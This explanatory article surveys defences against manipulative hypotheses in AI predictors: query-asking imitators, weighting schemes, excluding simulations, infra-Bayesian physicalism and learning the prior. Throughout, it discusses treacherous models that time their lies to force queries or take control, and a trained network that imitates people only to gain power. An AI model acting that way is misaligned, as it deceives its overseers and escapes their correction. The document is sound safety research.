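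The designers also need a safety margin, since bad luck can lower the true model's weight for a while. If its starting weight is w, the chance that it is ever excluded is at most α/w. With w at 0.001, they would need an α of 10^−5 to guarantee that this chance is at most 1%.

A lower cut-off lets in more models, which disagree more often, so the imitator asks more questions. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with A possible actions,

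expected total of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The total is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often. But for two actions and the figures above, the bound is about 5 × 10^19. If the true model's weight and α were both a tenth as large, the bound would be about 10,000 times higher.

The main safety theorem concerns events the demonstrator is unlikely to cause. If she would never cause some disaster, the imitator won't either, as long as the true model is always among the models selected. For disasters she might conceivably cause, the bound is extremely weak. With the same figures, it guarantees nothing even over a single step unless her chance of causing the disaster is below about one in 10^1,500,000.

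The algorithm did far better than its bounds in a toy test. The demonstrator was a travel agent who chose four features of a restaurant, such as whether it had a Michelin star, for three fussy clients. The imitator had 531,441 models of her. In 20 runs, it needed an average of 487 answers from her for roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit. If the models started with equal weights, the theorem would have allowed about 2 × 10^50 answers. But the test included no deceptive models, so it doesn't show how many questions manipulators could force the imitator to ask.

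### How many questions could manipulators force?

Christiano raised this problem in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the result. Suppose there are N equally likely hypotheses, only one of them honest, and N important decisions. On one decision, all the manipulators recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one manipulator predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, and the rest agree with the honest hypothesis. In every case one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and the predictor has to ask all N times because it can't tell which side is wrong.

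The number of questions therefore grows with 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, while the usual error bounds grow only with log(1/p). Christiano thought that p for a person was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would make it impossible to ask 1/p questions.

Cohen agreed with the arithmetic but thought the case was unrealistic. If half the remaining hypotheses fail on each new observation, the true one gains weight very quickly. Eventually its only serious rivals are hypotheses that can predict correctly, and the important quantity is the ratio of their weight to its own. A single manipulator, even one with a million times the weight of the true hypothesis, can be ruled out with one question at the moment it lies. A large ratio is a problem because it leaves room for many different manipulators.

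Christiano replied that the ratio could still be enormous. If the models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended one to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which could mean 2^100, or about 10^30, questions. Cohen estimated that the treacherous model would be longer.

They also disagreed about when manipulators would lie. As a group, manipulators would do best to lie at different moments, which would use up the demonstrator's time. Cohen expected each to prefer the most valuable moments, so that one question would catch many of them. But Christiano pointed out that a moment when discovery is nearly certain isn't valuable to a manipulator, so they would have a reason to choose moments when discovery is less likely.

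Kosoy proposed a simpler rule for predicting a person's yes-or-no answers when those answers involve no chance. The designers assume that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The predictor adds up the weight of the surviving hypotheses on each side. If one side leads by more than ε, the malign hypotheses can't have changed the winner, so the predictor gives that answer. It also answers if every surviving hypothesis agrees, and otherwise it asks the person.

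Early on, each question removes about half the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight is close to ε, each question still removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The total is therefore roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 0.001 and δ is a millionth, the malign hypotheses may outweigh the true one by 1,000 to 1, and the predictor makes about 10 + 1,000 queries. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for people whose answers involve no chance. For people who sometimes choose at random, he expected the number of queries to grow with the square of ε/δ, to about a million here. He still thought the ratio might be 2^100 or more, and noted that an efficient learning method would probably run one hypothesis most of the time instead of keeping all of them.

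Asking may not always be safe either. If many AI systems use this rule, they might all stop and wait for answers at the same time. Asking also requires someone who knows the answer. A person can say what she would do next, but if a laboratory wants to know whether a new machine will cure a disease, nobody may know until the machine is running.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a related approach that bounds the risk of an action before an AI takes it. The method searches for plausible but cautious hypotheses and uses the harm they predict to bound the harm under the true, unknown hypothesis. A guardrail could then reject any action whose bound is too high. The method doesn't require a person to answer questions, but manipulators whose hypotheses have enough weight to count as plausible could block a safe action by predicting harm.

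### Building in the anthropic update

The manipulators' lead comes largely from the anthropic update, so another approach is to give the intended model the same advantage. The prior would put extra weight on places where someone is using it to make an important decision. In the earlier example, where one data source in a quadrillion mattered, this would save the intended model about 50 bits.

To get the full saving, the designers' rule would have to be as selective as the manipulators' own. If it ruled out all but one source in a billion, it would save only 30 bits, and the manipulators would still be 20 bits ahead. The designers would have to specify what counts as an important decision, what counts as using the prior, and which universal machine the user has.

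In the discussion of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Kosoy suggested an indirect way to do part of this. The prior could let hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using very few bits. A program could then include the instruction "find the place where this code is running", which might be much shorter than a description of one camera. The designers could also supply models of physics, or rules for reading the agent's sensors, that hypotheses could use with almost no added length.

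Jessica Taylor, who wrote the post, thought a version of the problem would remain. Aliens who guessed the user's data could build their own predictors and feed them the same data followed by a misleading message. If they built enough of these, most predictors that had received the user's data would next receive the aliens' message, so a prior that searched for predictors would assign that message a high probability.

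Weighting predictors by importance might help, but it requires defining importance before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. If importance were measured by the volume of space a decision affects, for instance, aliens could give their copies of Earth control over a vast region that nobody wants. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right, and so was Christiano when they discussed it.

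Kosoy later sketched a prior that treats a world and its output channel differently. The world comes from the universal prior, so it needs a short description. The channel comes from a random table of rules with many states, so it can be complicated but must be easy to run. Because every hypothesis can have a complicated channel, Kosoy expected manipulators to gain nothing from having a simple one.

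Christiano had tried something similar and run into trouble with giant worlds that carry out every possible computation. Such a world is very simple, and a hypothesis can use its allowance to pick out whichever computation it needs. Kosoy answered that this would be much less likely than specifying the computation directly. The probability of picking out an n-bit program with a random table of m states is roughly m^−n, compared with 2^−n for specifying it directly. With 1,000 states and a 100-bit program, that is 10^−300 against about 10^−30. This seems to answer Christiano's objection, but the same arithmetic suggests that a complicated channel would also be less likely than a simple one, which is the problem the sketch was meant to solve.

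Christiano saw all such repairs as attempts to write down the "right" universal prior, and found them frightening because manipulators could exploit anything the designers missed. Possible gaps include the choice of programming language and logical facts that civilisations may learn as they evolve but that the prior doesn't take into account.

Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that a biased prior favours manipulators from worlds that fit the bias, and that these manipulators will tend to share it. They will therefore look for users in the wrong kind of world and be worse at predicting the real user.

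Christiano preferred to make the predictor good enough to find the gaps itself. If beings inside one of its hypotheses would notice that certain decisions matter more than others, the predictor should notice too and adjust its own reasoning. The designers wouldn't have to think of every gap in advance, but the predictor would have to reason at least as well as the beings trying to deceive it.

### Excluding simulated worlds

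One proposal for oracles is to give manipulators no weight at all. The designers describe two worlds that fit everything the oracle has observed. In one, it is part of a universe of stars and galaxies that obeys the laws of physics, and in the other, it is in a simulation run by another AI. They then tell the oracle to give the second world a prior probability of zero. This was meant to stop most superintelligences, but not one powerful enough to simulate the entire reachable universe.

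The designers would have to build the exclusion into the prior, or into the training process that produces it, before asking anything. Putting the instruction in the question wouldn't be enough, because simulators can give a simulated oracle the same instruction and then reward it for whatever answer they want.

They would then need to define which worlds to exclude. A rule against simulated predictors would not exclude alien zoos on real planets, programs that reason about zoos without simulating them, or manipulators who only calculate a camera's readings.

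A broader rule could exclude every world where someone chose the predictor's observations in order to influence it. That would also exclude the real world, because AI developers choose training data for that purpose.

The definition would also have to be nearly perfect. If it removed all but a millionth of the manipulators' weight, they would lose about 20 bits, so in the example where they started 100 bits ahead, they would still be 80 ahead. If the definition wrongly excluded a true hypothesis, the mistake would be permanent, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. For example, an AI that developers tested in a simulated environment could never conclude that it was in one.

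Kosoy has suggested that metacosmology might help designers construct an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. The designers would use metacosmology to work out who is likely to run simulations and what they would simulate. Kosoy warns that this might be very difficult in practice. The designers would have to anticipate the simulators that a superintelligent AI might later think of, and the prior would still give weight to hypotheses about any simulators they missed.

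### Describing the world instead of the agent's inputs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, tries to remove the output channel from the agent's hypotheses, so that manipulators can't gain by choosing a simple channel. Output channels cause trouble even without manipulators, as Kosoy illustrated to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel goes black. The AI might take seriously the idea that a constant of nature changes whenever this happens, because "all pixels are black" is a very short condition to add to a program. No physicist would consider this hypothesis, because a towel over one particular camera is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles and fields.

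A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical world from outside, together with what programs would output. It doesn't say where the agent is. The agent finds itself in the following way:

1. It takes its own source code with a particular input, such as the sight of a red room. The output is an action, such as raising the left or the right hand.
2. It compares how the physical world would look if the output were "left" and if it were "right".
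3. If the two worlds would look different, the hypothesis implies that the world is running this code on this input. It therefore predicts that the agent will see a red room.

In the earlier example, locating the camera took 190 bits in the intended model, and locating the manipulators' channel took 60. A physicalist hypothesis doesn't have to locate either one, so if both worlds take 300 bits to describe, the manipulators gain nothing by putting their message somewhere easy to read.

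They also gain nothing by running a trillion copies of the user, because under the theory it matters only whether a world runs the agent's code on a given input, not how many times. Kosoy doubts that the number of copies has a clear meaning. Two computers in separate rooms seem to be two copies, but it is much less clear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors counts as one copy or two.

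Manipulators whose world has simpler laws than the user's would still have an advantage. But if Kosoy's conjecture about agreement between physicalist agents is correct, other agents in the user's world would see that advantage too, so the manipulators couldn't convince only the machine they wanted to control.

The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory addresses the problem that an agent can't hold a complete description of a world that contains it. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across the set. For example, it might have a good theory of what happens on even-numbered days and no idea about odd-numbered days. An ordinary Bayesian with bad guesses about the odd days can fail to learn the pattern on the even days, but an infra-Bayesian can learn it without guessing about the odd ones.

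In the original version, this caution restricted what the agent could want. The agent could never be sure that a program wasn't running somewhere, so in the worst case it always was. The agent could therefore want a program to run but could never want one not to run, even if the program amounted to someone suffering. Kosoy called this rule, the monotonicity principle, the most controversial part of the framework.

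*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a new rule for inferring which programs a world runs. Hypotheses can now rule out that a particular program is running, so an agent can prefer that it doesn't run. Oddly, narrowing down the agent's beliefs about physics and mathematics can add possibilities about which programs are running, which never happened under the old rule.

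The largest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning. Nobody has proved a bound on a physicalist agent's regret, which is how much worse the agent does than if it had known from the start what kind of world it was in. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls such bounds essential for proving that an agent is safe. They are hard to prove because the agent can't undo the consequences of some experiments. The existing definitions also assume that the agent's memory hasn't been corrupted.

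It is also unclear how much computing power a physicalist agent would need. Kosoy said that with a limited version of the universal prior, the calculation would be possible but would take a great deal of computing power. The theory also requires accepting that a simulated thing is as good as the thing itself, because the agent's goals can refer only to programs and their outputs. An agent that wanted to make paperclips would be equally satisfied by a program that simulated a world full of them.

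Some agents might arrive at physicalism without being designed for it. AIXI can't, because a physicalist hypothesis must refer to the agent's source code, and AIXI's is infinitely long. But an agent that can experiment with a computer might find a short program that behaves as it does, and use it to form physicalist hypotheses. Kosoy thought this might reduce the danger from manipulators, though starting out physicalist would still have advantages.

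### Taking the prior from people

Christiano's own proposal, "Learning the prior", replaces program length with human judgement. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, the aim is to predict things that differ from the training data without relying on how a neural network happens to generalise. The method has three steps:

1. Search for a body of background knowledge, z, that people can understand and that explains the training data well.
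2. Give z to people and have them make predictions about a random sample of the new cases.
3. Train a network to imitate those predictions, and use it for the remaining new cases.

The network only has to fill in answers between cases that people have already judged. Generalizing from the old data to the new is harder, and it depends on z and on what people conclude from it.

To choose z, the method looks for the one that maximises

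P(z) × P(first label | z) × P(second label | z) × …

where people estimate every term. The first term is how plausible they find z before seeing the data. Suppose the task is to identify dog breeds, and people give one set of notes a prior probability of 90%. Using those notes, they give the correct breed a probability of 0.5 for each of 20 photographs. They find another set only 1% likely, but it raises the probability to 0.8 for each photograph. The second set wins by about 134 to 1, because its better predictions more than make up for seeming implausible at first.

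This would remove the advantage that manipulators get from having a short program. If z included the claim that beings in another universe were choosing the photographs, its prior weight would depend on how likely people thought that claim was, however few bits z took to write down.

However, people can judge z only if they understand it. A few pages of notes would be easy to check, but they couldn't capture everything a large network learns. Christiano considered letting z be a library, with another model giving people the parts they needed. About a year later, he had largely moved away from this idea and thought z would have to reflect something like the structure of the network itself. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought z would probably end up being a network's weights. If so, the proposal depends on people being able to interpret those weights.

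A large z also makes P(z) hard to estimate. If a library contains 1,000 statements that are each 99% likely, the probability that they are all true could be about one in 23,000, if they are independent, or 99%, if they are either all true or all false. People can't consider every statement at once, so they would have to estimate P(z) from small groups of statements.

Small groups of statements may not contain enough information. If you roll a four-sided die, the statements "it shows 1 or 2", "it shows 1 or 3" and "it shows 1 or 4" are all true only when it shows 1, which has a probability of 1/4. If the last statement is instead "it shows 2 or 3", any two of the statements still have a 1/4 chance of being true together, but all three can't be. Someone who checked only pairs couldn't tell the two cases apart, and an AI arguing for a false z could take advantage of that.

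Irving suggested that connections between statements might have no natural boundaries. A model could produce a long series of sentences, each almost the same as the one before, that starts with huskies looking like wolves and ends with ripe tomatoes being red. The first and last would be independent, but there would be no obvious place to divide the series into groups. Irving and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the next step was to understand when estimates from small groups fail, so people could allow for the errors.

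Even a perfect z wouldn't protect the last step of the method. The final network is trained to answer as people would, but Shah pointed out that it might do so only because this helps it gain power. The prior people chose wouldn't prevent this, because the network would still learn to imitate them through ordinary training.
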